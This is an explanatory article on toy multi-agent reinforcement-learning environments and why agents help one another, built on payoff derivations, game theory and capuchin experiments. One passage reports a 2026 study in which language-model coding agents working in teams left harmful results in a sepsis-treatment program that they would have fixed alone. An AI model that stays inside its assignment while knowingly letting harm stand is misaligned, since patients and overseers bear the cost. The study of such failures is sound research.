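# Toy multi-agent environments in which agents depend on each other: what they show about helping

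## What these environments are and why people build them

A toy multi-agent environment is a small simulated world in which two or more computer-controlled players, called agents, act on the same surroundings and affect one another's results. Researchers use these environments to study how cooperation arises. In one, two characters hop along a strip of ground and lose energy on rough patches. The screen scrolls only while both move forward, so when one runs out of energy and can no longer hop, the other cannot advance either. The other character can wait, since its partner may still catch a passing fly and recover, or it can spend one unit of its own energy to give the partner two, which lets both move on.

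The game Frog and Toad, from Wyrick's *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), has a scrolling rule that is an example of *enforced interdependence*, a rule of the environment that makes one agent's progress, survival or reward depend on its partner's condition. *Depletion* is a fall in energy that leaves an agent unable to act normally. A *stall* occurs when the shared world stops advancing because one agent is depleted.

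### Agents, rewards and learning in company

Most research on such worlds uses reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes some of the world, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward the agent collects. An *episode* is one run of the game, from a starting state until a time limit or an event such as an agent's death ends it.

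Rewards that come later count for less. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) uses the standard form, in which the agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number below 1. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value if γ is 0.99, but less than 0.003 per cent if γ is 0.9. The choice of γ matters a good deal for helping, because an agent that helps gives up reward at once and any return comes later.

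When an agent learns alone, the rules of its environment stay fixed, but adding a second learner makes the environment change during training. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents in which each treated the other as part of the environment. For either agent, the environment therefore changed whenever the other's policy did, a problem called non-stationarity. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that each learner would face an ordinary single-agent problem if the other agents kept their policies fixed. Suppose an agent tries reviving its partner early in training, when the partner still acts at random and soon collapses again. The revival earns almost nothing, so the agent lowers its estimate of the action's value. By the time the partner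 has learned to manage its energy, that estimate is out of date, but the agent may now rarely try the revivals that would correct it.

Much work on cooperative agents gives the whole team one shared reward; *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a recent example. Under a shared reward, the helper also receives anything that a revived partner earns, so it has an obvious reason to help. Why an agent helps becomes an interesting question only when each agent has its own reward.

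### What counts as help

*Help* is an action by which an agent gives something up and improves its partner's condition. An agent that happens to clear its partner's path while walking to its own food isn't helping in this sense, because it gives up nothing. Handing food to a partner that is already full doesn't count either, since the partner is no better off.

This definition counts only the immediate cost, unlike the usual definition in biology. Biologists commonly follow Hamilton's classification, which sorts social behaviour by its effect on actor and recipient: mutual benefit where both gain, selfishness where the actor gains and the recipient loses, altruism where the actor loses and the recipient gains, and spite where both lose. *The Limits of Our Explanation*, a paper on cooperation in a bacterium, makes clear that these gains and losses are measured over a lifetime. If we measure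 Frog and Toad the same way, with total reward standing in for reproductive success, an agent that gives a unit of energy to revive a stalled partner will often gain more than it loses. In those cases, the help counts as mutual benefit rather than altruism.

Adopting the biologists' accounting would settle too early what one wants to find out. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* notes that when a behaviour carries at least a momentary cost, whether it counts as mutualistic or as costly cooperation depends on how one explains it. A definition based on immediate cost identifies the behaviour without assuming an explanation.

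Two explanations of helping matter most. *Instrumental helping* is helping because it raises the helper's own later reward. *Other-regarding helping* is helping because the partner's condition itself counts in what the helper pursues. Suppose a van breaks down on a single-track lane. The driver behind helps push it because she cannot pass until it moves, which is instrumental helping. A walker could easily get past, but he pushes too because he feels sorry for the van's driver, which is other-regarding helping. An observer would see them doing the same thing, but if the van had stopped on the verge, where other cars could pass, only the walker would have pushed.

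Neither term implies that a program has feelings. In a reinforcement learner, the difference lies in what training maximises. The partner's condition may be part of that objective, or it may matter only because it affects the agent's own reward. Wyrick calls the help that Frog and Toad encourages "tactical altruism", which is instrumental under the definitions above.

### Dilemmas and stalls

Research on cooperation among learning agents has mostly used a different sort of world, the *social dilemma*, in which each agent does better by not cooperating, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does. In the version that Leibo and colleagues give, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator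 with 0.

Leibo and colleagues write R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection, T for the temptation payoff of a lone defector and S for the "sucker" payoff of a lone cooperator. A game is a social dilemma when R exceeds both P and S, 2R exceeds T + S, and players have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both.

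Researchers then extended the idea from one-shot choices to games that unfold over time. In Gathering, a 2017 DeepMind game, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and an apple reappears some time after an agent takes it. Either agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the target from the game for a set period. A hit earns nothing, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often where apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and much less where apples were plentiful.

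To find out what sort of game Gathering was, Leibo and colleagues took peaceful policies from the mild settings and aggressive ones from the harsh settings, matched them against each other and averaged the results to get the four payoffs. Most of the settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. When apples were abundant there was no reason to defect, so Gathering is a dilemma only in some settings. Agents with a higher discount factor, which give more weight to future rewards, were more aggressive, probably because removing a rival yields its apples only later.

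When one player drops out of Gathering, the other has the orchard to itself, whereas in Frog and Toad the other is stuck. If a healthy agent loses everything when its partner stalls, it gets no temptation payoff from leaving its partner there, so greed is no longer a motive. Selfish and joint interest then largely coincide. They can still diverge because helping uses a unit of energy, and an agent whose partner may recover unaided has a reason to hold back and save it.

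Agents depend on each other less when teamwork earns a bonus than when it is required. Leibo and colleagues also built Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey and a capture earns a larger reward when both are near. A lone wolf can still catch the prey for a smaller reward. Depending on the size of the bonus and the capture radius, the payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma or one of two milder dilemmas. In Frog and Toad, neither agent can make progress alone.

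*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) measures how far apart selfish and joint interests are. Its "self-interest level" is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while the agents exchange the rest to resolve the dilemma. When the two interests coincide completely, no exchange is needed and each agent keeps everything. Cooperation therefore means something different depending on whether the interests conflict. An agent that holds its fire in an orchard where fruit is scarce is giving up a gain, so its restraint needs explaining, whereas an agent that revives its partner during a stall may only have learned what benefits itself.

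### Monkeys behind a mesh

Several of these environments take their layout from an experiment with animals. In *Food transfers through mesh in brown capuchins* (1997), the primatologist Frans de Waal put pairs of adult capuchin monkeys in a test chamber, separated by a mesh partition. One monkey had pieces of cucumber for 20 minutes, then the other had slices of apple for 20 minutes. Food crossed the mesh, and among females the transfers were reciprocal: the more one female let her partner have in the first period, the more she tended to get in the second.

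The mesh stops a dominant monkey from seizing the food, and an owner who wants to keep it all only has to sit in the far corner, next to the bowl. Food therefore changes hands only if the owner comes close and tolerates the other's reaching. An opaque back wall also keeps the rest of the group out of sight, so the design isolates one monkey's tolerance of another when only one of them has food to give.

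Food sharing among capuchin monkeys doesn't by itself show a wish to help. De Waal's *Attitudinal reciprocity in food sharing among brown capuchin monkeys* (2000) recorded 9,896 food interactions and reports that the owner, the monkey with the food, actively handed it over in only 0.3 per cent of transfers. Nearly always, the partner reached through the mesh between them and took pieces that the owner held or had dropped. De Waal calls this "facilitated taking". Owners left more whole pieces by the mesh when they were alone than when they had a neighbour, which weakens the idea that a monkey carrying food to the mesh is making an offer. Owners also gave up little by sharing, since they ate most of the food and probably the best of it.

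De Waal then repeated the test six times with each of 16 pairs of females, always in the same roles. When the first owner had been more generous than her average for that partner, the second owner was more generous too. A stable friendship cannot explain these changes between tests. He suggests that the monkeys mirror each other's attitude without keeping track of favors. He concedes that a passing mood shared by both animals could produce the same pattern, because he had not controlled how much food passed between them in the first period.

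In the mesh experiment, the owner can eat even if its neighbour gets nothing. De Waal and Berger (2000) came closer to enforced interdependence with a tray so heavy that two monkeys had to pull it in together, although only one of its two bowls held apple. Pairs succeeded in 39 per cent of these trials, against 89 per cent when both bowls held apple. The owner's partner collected more pieces through the mesh after a joint pull than after the owner had pulled in a lighter tray alone, and partners pulled two to three times as often when the previous trial had succeeded. The experiment could not show whether partners got more food in return for their help or because the monkeys were in a good mood.

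Yoshida and Man modelled their smallest simulated world on the mesh experiment. An agent called the Possessor has food and either eats it or passes it to a Partner that can do nothing for itself. Most of the capuchins did no more than let a neighbour pick up scraps, whereas the Possessor goes without a meal when it passes food. Passing food counts as help by the definition above.

### Why the worlds are so small

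Animal results are hard to interpret, which is one reason to move from monkeys to simulations. Hattori and colleagues reported in 2012 that capuchins shared less food after seeing their partner eat, as though they took its hunger into account. Schino, Francesconi and Addessi (2025), in *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys?*, tested this again with 15 monkeys over 278 sessions. They gave the partner banana, carrot or nothing, either in view of the monkey that would later have food to share or hidden from it. Neither what the partner got nor whether the other monkey could see it changed how much food passed through the mesh afterwards. But the two experiments also differed in the foods, the length of the sessions and the kinship of the female pairs, and Schino and colleagues could not say whether any of these differences explained the different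 results. In a simulation, a programmer can change one rule and leave the rest of the code unchanged. Leibo and colleagues did this in Gathering, where they varied how long apples took to regrow and how long removed players stayed out of the game.

Researchers can also list everything that can happen in a small world. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing world, each of the two agents has either high or low energy, which makes four combinations, and the Possessor can either eat the food or pass it, so one diagram can show every case. From this diagram, they argue that a Possessor whose reward depends only on its own energy should always eat, because eating restores its energy while passing risks a drop.

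Such a result is useful to have before training starts. When an agent in a large, complicated game fails to help, it may have failed to learn that helping would benefit it, or helping may never have been beneficial. We can't tell which from its behaviour alone, but we can if we can compute the best policy. Frog and Toad is already too big to draw, since Wyrick found about six million distinct states through random play. But its rules are simple enough that Wyrick could write a function to approximate the best action in each state, then train a network on those answers instead of having it learn by trial and error.

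To test whether the healthy character helps only because it needs the other player, one could let the screen scroll for a single player and keep everything else the same, including the energy that helping takes. The test is whether the healthy character still gives up its unit of energy.

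## How a stalled world makes helping pay

Whether a selfish player would still help if the screen could scroll without its partner depends on how much energy a rescue uses and how much the player loses when its partner stalls. Wyrick's rules set the energy. The loss is harder to work out, because a stalled player may recover by itself and a healthy one may have room to carry on.

### The rules of Frog and Toad

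Frog and Toad travel from left to right across a window 32 characters wide. Each space of ground is either solid or rough, and flies hover above some spaces. The players have identical abilities, and each has its own energy and score. The window scrolls only while both move forward, and neither may leave it. Rough ground drains energy, and a player left with none is stuck until it catches a fly or its partner helps it.

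On each turn a player chooses one of four actions:

- Hop: it moves forward one space and scores 1 point. It needs at least 1 unit of energy to hop, but the hop itself uses none.
- Jump: it tries to catch a fly overhead. A catch restores up to 4 units, to a maximum of 20. A player with no energy can still jump.
- Leap: it moves forward five spaces for 1 unit, which can carry it over rough ground.
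- Help: it gives up 1 unit and its partner gains 2. There is also a 25 per cent chance that the partner leaps forward.

A hop on solid ground uses no energy, so a player with 1 unit moves there as well as a player with 20. Players need energy only as a reserve for rough ground, for leaps and for helping others. Giving away one unit out of twelve therefore makes little difference to a player, but giving away its last unit leaves it unable to move.

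### A depletion and a rescue

Wyrick's description doesn't specify every detail, so the example below assumes that both players act at the same time, that each rough space takes 1 unit, and that the window moves on one space whenever both hop. The window's spaces are numbered from 1 on the left to 32 on the right. Frog stands on space 30 with 6 units. Toad stands on space 24 with 2 units, facing two rough spaces that Frog has already leapt over.

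| Turn | Frog | Toad | Frog's energy | Toad's energy | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hops | hops onto rough ground | 6 | 1 | moves |
| 2 | hops | hops onto rough ground | 6 | 0 | moves |
| 3 | hops to space 31 | jumps, catches nothing | 6 | 0 | still |
| 4 | hops to space 32 | jumps, catches nothing | 6 | 0 | still |
| 5 | helps | jumps, catches nothing | 5 | 2 | still |
| 6 | hops | hops | 5 | 2 | moves |

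Toad could have avoided the stall by leaping over both rough spaces, which would have used 1 unit of energy and left it with 1, enough to keep hopping. After Toad stalls, Frog still scores on turns 3 and 4 because it has two free spaces ahead. By turn 5 Frog has reached the edge and cannot hop, so if it uses the turn to rescue Toad, it uses a unit of energy but loses no points. In one rescue out of four, Toad would also have leapt forward and closed most of the gap.

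If Frog had helped on turn 3 instead, it would have scored nothing on that turn and then hopped on turns 4, 5 and 6, for 3 points since the stall began. It also gets 3 by waiting, so the delay doesn't lower its score, and if Toad had caught a fly on turn 3 or 4, Frog would have kept its unit of energy. But the delay reduces Toad's score over those four turns from 3 points to 1.

### When a selfish player should help

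This simplified model is this reference's own, not Wyrick's, and for now it leaves out the free spaces in the window. An agent receives a reward of 1 per step while the world moves and 1 − D while it stalls. D is the *degree of dependence*, the share of its reward that an agent loses while its partner is depleted. Wyrick uses D for a similar quantity between 0 and 1 but gives no formula for it. The partner recovers by itself with probability q at each step. Helping reduces the agent's reward by c and works at once, so the world moves again from the next step. After that, the partner does not become depleted again.

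The partner is down now, so the present step brings 1 − D whatever the agent does. An agent that helps pays c and then receives 1 at every later step, each discounted by γ:

(1 − D) − c + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

If the agent never helps, the chance that its partner is still down t steps later is (1 − q)ᵗ. The expected reward at that step is 1 − D(1 − q)ᵗ, and the total is

(1 − D) + γ[1 − D(1 − q)] + γ²[1 − D(1 − q)²] + …

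Subtracting the second total from the first cancels the present step and all the rewards of 1, which leaves

−c + D[γ(1 − q) + γ²(1 − q)² + γ³(1 − q)³ + …].

Each term in the bracket is the previous one multiplied by γ(1 − q), so the bracket adds up to γ(1 − q) / (1 − γ(1 − q)). Helping pays when the whole expression is positive, that is, when

c < D · γ(1 − q) / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

The fraction on the right is the expected number of further stalled steps if the agent does nothing, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying it by D gives the expected lost reward.

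Take γ = 0.95 and D = 1, so that a stall costs the agent everything. If the partner can never recover alone, q is 0 and the limit on c is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The agent should give up as much as 19 steps' worth of reward to end the stall. (The sum is the same in a world where a partner's death ends the episode, because there too the agent loses all its later reward.) If q is 0.1, the limit is 0.855 / 0.145, or about 5.9. If q is 0.5, it is 0.475 / 0.525, or about 0.9, and a rescue that costs a full step's reward is no longer worth it. Other discount factors give the following limits:

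| Chance of recovering alone (q) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Patience makes a large difference only when the partner is unlikely to recover alone. When q is 0.5, most stalls end within a step or two, so the weight an agent gives to the distant future hardly matters.

An agent might also wait one step and help only if its partner is still down. This avoids c now, but with probability 1 − q the agent loses D at the next step and incurs c anyway. Helping now is better when c < γ(1 − q)(c + D). Solving for c gives the same limit as before, so in this model an agent gains nothing by delaying a rescue that is worth making.

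Assuming that a revived partner stays on its feet favors helping. Frog gives only 2 units, which Toad would soon use up on a long stretch of rough ground. If a healthy partner collapses with probability p at each step, the denominator of the fraction becomes 1 − γ(1 − q − p). With γ = 0.95 and both q and p at 0.1, the limit falls from 5.9 to about 3.6.

Applying the inequality to the game requires converting energy into points. A fly restores up to 4 units and takes a turn in which the player might have hopped for 1 point, so replacing a unit means giving up about a quarter of a point when flies are within reach. A leader at the edge of the window could not have hopped anyway, so c is about 0.25. At q = 0.1 the limit is 5.9, more than twenty times c. These figures are rough, but only a large error would overturn the result.

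Helping would still benefit the leader if dependence were much weaker. If the leader lost only a fraction D of its reward in a stall, it would also give up the 1 − D it could have earned on the turn it spent helping, so c would be 0.25 + (1 − D). This is less than 5.9D when D is above about 0.18. An agent that cares only about its own score should therefore help in Frog and Toad, even if four-fifths of the dependence were removed.

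### Flies, spare room and free energy

In the game, the chance of recovering alone varies from stall to stall. A player at zero energy can jump but cannot walk to a fly. If there is a fly directly above it, q may be close to 1, and as q approaches 1 the limit on c falls to zero. If there is no fly and none arrives, q is 0. Wyrick's network receives the position of every fly, so a player can in principle tell these cases apart. A selfish player would rescue a partner with no fly above it and let a partner under a fly feed itself. A player that cared about its partner might well do the same, because a fly restores up to 4 units and help only 2, so failing to help a partner under a fly is not a sign of indifference.

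Free spaces in the window, or slack, do more to change the incentive. Under the published rules, a leader whose partner has run out of energy can keep hopping and scoring until it reaches the right-hand edge, so its D is 0 until then and 1 at the edge. Wyrick's statement that both players are effectively stalled once one runs out of energy is therefore true of the leader only at that edge. A leader just in front of a partner stuck at the left-hand edge could have 30 free spaces.

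Slack restores the reason to delay that the simpler model had removed. If the leader can wait k steps before the stall reduces its reward, it has to help only if its partner is still down at that point, which has probability (1 − q)ᵏ. Discounting also multiplies the loss from helping by γᵏ, so the expected loss falls from c to c[γ(1 − q)]ᵏ. With γ = 0.95, q = 0.1 and ten free spaces, that is about a fifth of the loss from helping at once. Even when the partner can't recover without help, discounting alone reduces the loss to about 60 per cent of c.

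The stalled partner may lose ten points over those ten steps so that the leader can save part of one unit of energy. If the two players shared a score, the leader should help straight away, so the window makes selfish and joint interests differ in a game designed to align them. It also makes behaviour harder to interpret, because a researcher who counted only rescues within five steps of a stall would record a patient, selfish leader as one that had never learned to help. A narrower window would shorten the delay, and a rule that froze both players together would remove it.

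Another gap is that helping creates energy, because the partner gains more than the giver loses. If two healthy players help each other on the same turn, each loses 1 unit and gains 2, and they can repeat this up to whatever maximum applies. This works even when the pair has almost no energy. If Frog has 1 unit and Toad has none, Frog can give its last unit to Toad, who then has 2 and gives one back. The pair ends up with 3 units where it had 1. A player that trusts its partner to return the favour can therefore risk giving away the last of its energy.

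When both players are healthy, the exchange between them has the structure of a Donation Prisoner's Dilemma, one of seven games that language models play in *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026). A player in that game can give up some of its own payoff to benefit every other player, or give nothing. So Frog and Toad contains a standard social dilemma alongside the rescue problem. During a stall, a player benefits from reviving its partner even if the partner never gives anything back. Once both players are healthy, giving energy is worthwhile only if the gift is likely to bring one in return.

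Wyrick wanted the energy a helper gives up to discourage unnecessary altruism, and doubling the gift works against that. In the exchange, each player gives up a hop to gain only 1 unit, while a fly can supply 4, but the exchange needs no fly. Players that had discovered it would perform many help actions when nobody was in distress. Wyrick's network learned from ready-made answers and could not discover the exchange, but a reinforcement learner exploring the same game might. If the recipient got only the 1 unit the helper gave up, a gift would still get a stalled partner moving, but players would gain no energy by exchanging gifts.

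### A second possible helper

With three players, two healthy ones can help when the third runs out of energy. For each healthy player, q, the chance per step that the stall ends without its help, now includes the chance that the other helps. If the stalled player recovers alone with chance 0.1 per step and the other healthy player helps with chance 0.4, then q = 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. With γ = 0.95 and D = 1, this lowers the limit on c from 5.9 to about 1.1. A rescue with c = 3 would therefore be well worth making for a lone helper, but not for either of two helpers that each expect the other to help with chance 0.4.

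Game theorists call this situation the volunteer's dilemma, which Diekmann introduced in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). In the compact version that Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke give, n players learn at the same moment of a task that needs at least one volunteer. Each volunteer loses c, and every player gains 1 if anyone volunteers and nothing otherwise. Diekmann points out that, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, this game has no dominant strategy, or choice that is always best, because a player should volunteer only if nobody else will.

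If all the players follow the same rule, each must volunteer at random with some probability. A volunteer is sure of 1 − c, while a player who holds back gets 1 unless all the others hold back too. A player will randomise only if the two choices are equally good on average, so the chance that none of the other n − 1 players volunteers must equal c. Each player therefore holds back with probability c^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody volunteers is c times that. Adding players makes it more likely that the job stays undone. For c = 0.25, nobody volunteers about 6 per cent of the time with two players, 12.5 per cent with three and 21 per cent with ten. Randomising gives each player 1 − c on average, the same as volunteering every time.

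A stall differs in that players who don't help on one step can reconsider on the next. The inequality still applies if q includes the other player's help. Let r be the chance per step that the other healthy player helps, and let q again be the stalled player's chance of recovering alone. Each helper is indifferent between acting and waiting when 1 − r = c / [(c + D)γ(1 − q)]. With γ = 0.95, D = 1, q = 0.1 and a loss to the helper of c = 3, r is about 0.12. The stalled player then stays down for a little over two extra steps on average, whereas it would have been revived at once if only one player could help. With c = 0.25, r is about 0.77 and the extra delay almost vanishes. A group is therefore largely protected from the dilemma when helpers lose little by helping, as in Frog and Toad.

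People seem to escape it in another way. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave every member of a group except one a $10 bonus. Any of the others could volunteer to give up a small sum so that this person received most of a bonus too, and only the first to volunteer paid. Each had 30 seconds to decide and could not see whether anyone else had volunteered. When helping cost $4 and was anonymous, 40 per cent of people refused if they were the only possible donor, and between 51 and 61 per cent refused if there were two to seven possible donors. But if each of seven people refuses 55 per cent of the time, as in the largest groups, the chance that all seven refuse is below 2 per cent. Recipients were therefore far better off with many possible donors than with one, the opposite of what the equilibrium predicts.

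Bergstrom and colleagues credit this to "let-me-do-it" types, who want to be the one who helps and volunteer as early as possible. They estimate this group's share at 15 to 36 per cent, depending on the cost of helping and whether donors received public recognition. A second group, "last-resort" types, would help if nobody else did but prefer to leave it to someone else. The 30-second clock let them wait, as slack lets a leader wait in Frog and Toad. When helping was anonymous and cost $1, 26 to 33 per cent of subjects in groups with several possible donors chose the last possible moment to volunteer. The comparison with a stall is limited because donors in the experiment got no money back from a rescue. A reinforcement learner rewarded only for its own points has no preference for being the one who helps, so a group of such learners would need another way out of the dilemma.

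Language models volunteer less when volunteers must give up more, as game theory predicts, but the drop is much smaller than predicted. Liu and colleagues had copies of the same model play a repeated volunteer's dilemma for 200 rounds, with each copy seeing up to the last 40. They tested seven families of small open-weight models at three stages of training. When the share of the benefit that a volunteer gave up rose from one-eighth to seven-eighths, volunteering fell from 81 to 70 per cent in models that had only been pretrained, from 52 to 42 per cent after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and from 46 to 34 per cent after further training on preferences or rewards. In a single round with three players, the same change would lower the equilibrium rate from about 65 per cent to 6.

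Two potential helpers can also settle into unequal roles. If one always helps, the other does best by never helping. The first then does best to keep helping, provided a lone helper gains more from the rescue than it loses by carrying it out. The stalled partner waits no longer than it would with a single helper. Independent learners might develop these roles during training, or a designer can assign them.

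Assigning the role worked in a different setting. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked language-model agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, with a safety goal and a cost goal that no program could both meet. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for a single agent's, but with Sonnet 4.6 it was only about 1 point lower. Agents in teams tended to keep to their assigned tasks even when they saw harmful results that they would have fixed when working alone. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Teams returned to the single-agent level most reliably when one coder was responsible for the safety of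 the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements.

The coders shared a goal and were not saving energy at one another's expense. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to agents staying within the limits of their assignments, which is often sensible. The failure still resembles two healthy players each waiting for the other to help, and the same remedy applies to the game. In a three-player Frog and Toad, if only the nearest healthy player were allowed to help, that player would have nobody else to wait for and would face the two-player calculation again at each stall.

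## Tying agents together through survival or reward

In Frog and Toad, a healthy player loses points only while its partner is down, and the game continues afterwards. Some environments are harsher and end the episode for both agents when either one dies. Others change only the reward, giving each agent part of what its partner earns. With some rewards, ending the episode gives a healthy agent no reason to help, even though it seems to be the strongest way to tie the agents together.

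### When one death ends the episode for both

Yoshida and Man use this rule in their food-sharing world with two agents, a Possessor and a Partner. An agent with high energy drops to low with probability 0.1 at each step and stays low until it gets food. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends. A Partner that starts with high energy and never gets food lasts about 20 steps on average, so a Possessor that always eats will soon end its own episode.

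Whether that matters to the Possessor depends on the rewards it would have received in the remaining steps. Ending the episode is equivalent to giving the agent a reward of 0 at every later step. If each of those rewards would have been 1, then with γ = 0.99 the agent loses 99, the same as in a stall that stops all its rewards for good. If each would have been 0, it loses nothing, and if each would have been −1, it gains 99.

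Suppose that helping reduces the agent's reward by c and prevents its partner's death, which would otherwise occur with probability 0.1. If the agent receives +1 per step, helping increases its expected return as long as c is below 9.9. At 0 per step, helping lowers its return whenever c is above 0. At −1 per step, helping lowers its return even when c is 0, and hastening its partner's death would raise it.

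Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved the single-agent version for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They treat death as the point when the agent stops receiving observations, and show that the agent behaves as if death were a state with zero reward forever. If rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

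Shifting the reward scale from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is enough to turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. Adding a constant to every reward normally changes nothing, because in an endless world it raises or lowers every policy's total by the same amount. Where agents can die, the constant counts only for the steps they live through, so it rewards or penalizes staying alive. A designer who subtracts a little reward at each step to make agents hurry may also give them a reason to let each other die.

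Martin and colleagues also studied an agent that has to learn about its environment and lives only once. It becomes increasingly confident that it is safe, however dangerous its environment really is, because it gathers evidence only while it is alive. Agents in toy worlds don't have this problem because their episodes restart after each death, so they can see many deaths during training and learn what leads to them.

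### Why a well-fed agent has nothing to lose

Yoshida and Man's Possessor gets a reward for becoming better fed, not for being alive or well fed. Its *drive*, H, measures how far its internal state is from where it should be, and its reward at each step is β(H now − H next), where β is a positive constant. The reward is positive when the Possessor lowers its drive by eating while hungry, and negative when it grows hungrier.

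Rewards of this kind nearly cancel over time. Call the drive now H₀ and the drive at the following steps H₁, H₂ and so on. Over three steps, without discounting, the agent receives β times

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + (H₂ − H₃) = H₀ − H₃.

Every drive between the first and the last drops out, so an agent that grows hungry and eats again ends up where it started. Discounting leaves a small remainder, and the total over an endless future is

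β[H₀ − (1 − γ)(H₁ + γH₂ + γ²H₃ + …)].

The weights on the later drives, 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ and so on, add up to 1. Continuing is therefore worth β times the difference between the agent's current drive and a weighted average of its later drives. Drive is never negative, so an agent at its set point, where H is 0, can expect a total of at most 0. If the episode ends, the agent loses nothing and avoids the small net loss that later hunger would bring.

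A hungry agent can gain reward if the episode continues. In Yoshida and Man's grid world, drive is the square of the distance between an agent's energy and its set point, the reward scale β is 100, and an agent dies when that distance exceeds 1. An agent 0.9 below its set point can therefore gain up to 81 points by surviving and recovering, while an agent 0.1 below can gain 1 point and an agent at its set point can gain none. The incentive to keep the episode going is strongest when an agent is hungriest and least able to help, and it disappears once the agent has enough energy to help.

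In the food-sharing world, the outcome depends heavily on the form of the reward. The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. A Possessor that always eats keeps its energy high, so all its later rewards are 0. If it passes the food once, it has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low energy. That drop reduces its reward by about 2.94 (taking β as 1), but it gets the same amount back by eating on the next step. With γ = 0.99, the expected net loss is about 0.003. The Possessor gets no reward for the Partner living longer, so nothing offsets even this small loss.

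A purely selfish Possessor should share food if it instead receives 1 for every step on which its own energy is high and 0 when it is low. Each pass would then reduce its reward by 0.1 on average. Passing every fifth step would keep the Partner alive, even if the Possessor couldn't see how hungry the Partner was, and would reduce the Possessor's reward by only about 0.02 per step. The episode would then last until its 2,000-step limit, giving the Possessor more steps on which to earn reward.

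A third option is to set the Possessor's reward at each step to −H, the negative of its current drive. Even with high energy, it receives about −0.05 per step, so continuing is worth about −5 and it should let the Partner starve. All three rewards favor a well-fed Possessor over a hungry one, but they lead to three different conclusions about whether it should help.

In the experiments, a Possessor rewarded only for reducing its own drive rarely passed food, although the Partner's death would end the episode for both. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) is an earlier version of the work with the same ending rule and reward. In it, Yoshida and Man take this result to suggest that agents need some motive beyond regulating their own internal state (homeostasis). The cancelling, which neither version works out, supports the narrower conclusion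 that agents need a further motive when their reward tracks changes in drive. A reward for each well-fed step would have given a selfish Possessor a reason to share.

Even then, the Possessor would have a reason to keep the Partner alive but not to keep it from going hungry. If the Possessor could see the Partner's energy, it would do best to wait until about the ninth hungry step before passing food. The Partner's energy would stay high for ten steps on average, then low for about nine, so the Partner would be hungry for nearly half its life.

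### Adding the partner's reward to one's own

When agents share reward, helping can benefit the giver even without a crisis. Each agent maximises its own reward plus w times its partner's, where w is the *coupling weight*. A gift that reduces the giver's reward by c and raises the partner's by b changes the giver's total by −c + w·b, so the giver benefits when w·b exceeds c. If agents in Frog and Toad were rewarded for energy, giving up 1 unit so that the partner gains 2 would benefit the giver whenever w was above one half.

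This condition contains no discount factor or chance of recovery, because the partner's gain counts for the giver on the same step. Coupling also avoids the problem with drive-reduction rewards. In some of their experiments, Yoshida and Man add half the Partner's drive to the Possessor's, so a well-fed Possessor with a hungry Partner still has a drive to reduce and earns a reward by passing food.

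A more general version gives each reward its own weight. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, start from a formula social psychologists use to describe how much people value others' gains: α × own reward + (1 − α) × other's reward. An agent is completely selfish when α = 1 and completely selfless when α = 0. Dividing by α gives the form above with w = (1 − α) / α, so equal weights correspond to w = 1.

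Agents that care about each other's rewards may still divide the work unevenly. In Cleanup, one of the two games that Wei and colleagues used, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, which earns nothing. An agent that values the others' rewards has a reason to clean, but the others can then stay in the orchard and eat. Wei and colleagues therefore added a preference for even rewards, which made the contributions mutual. Their agents earned more reward in total and divided it more evenly than ordinary learners or agents that only disliked inequality.

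When every agent receives the group's total reward, an agent may also learn to do very little, because it is rewarded for its partner's work. Wei and colleagues, following earlier work, call this the "lazy agent" problem.

### Letting similarity set the weight

One way to choose w is to compare the agents' "genes", as Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) do in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*. Each agent has a genotype, which is a list of numbers, and the similarity h between two agents is the share of positions at which their lists match. An agent's *inclusive reward* is its own reward plus each other agent's reward multiplied by the pair's h.

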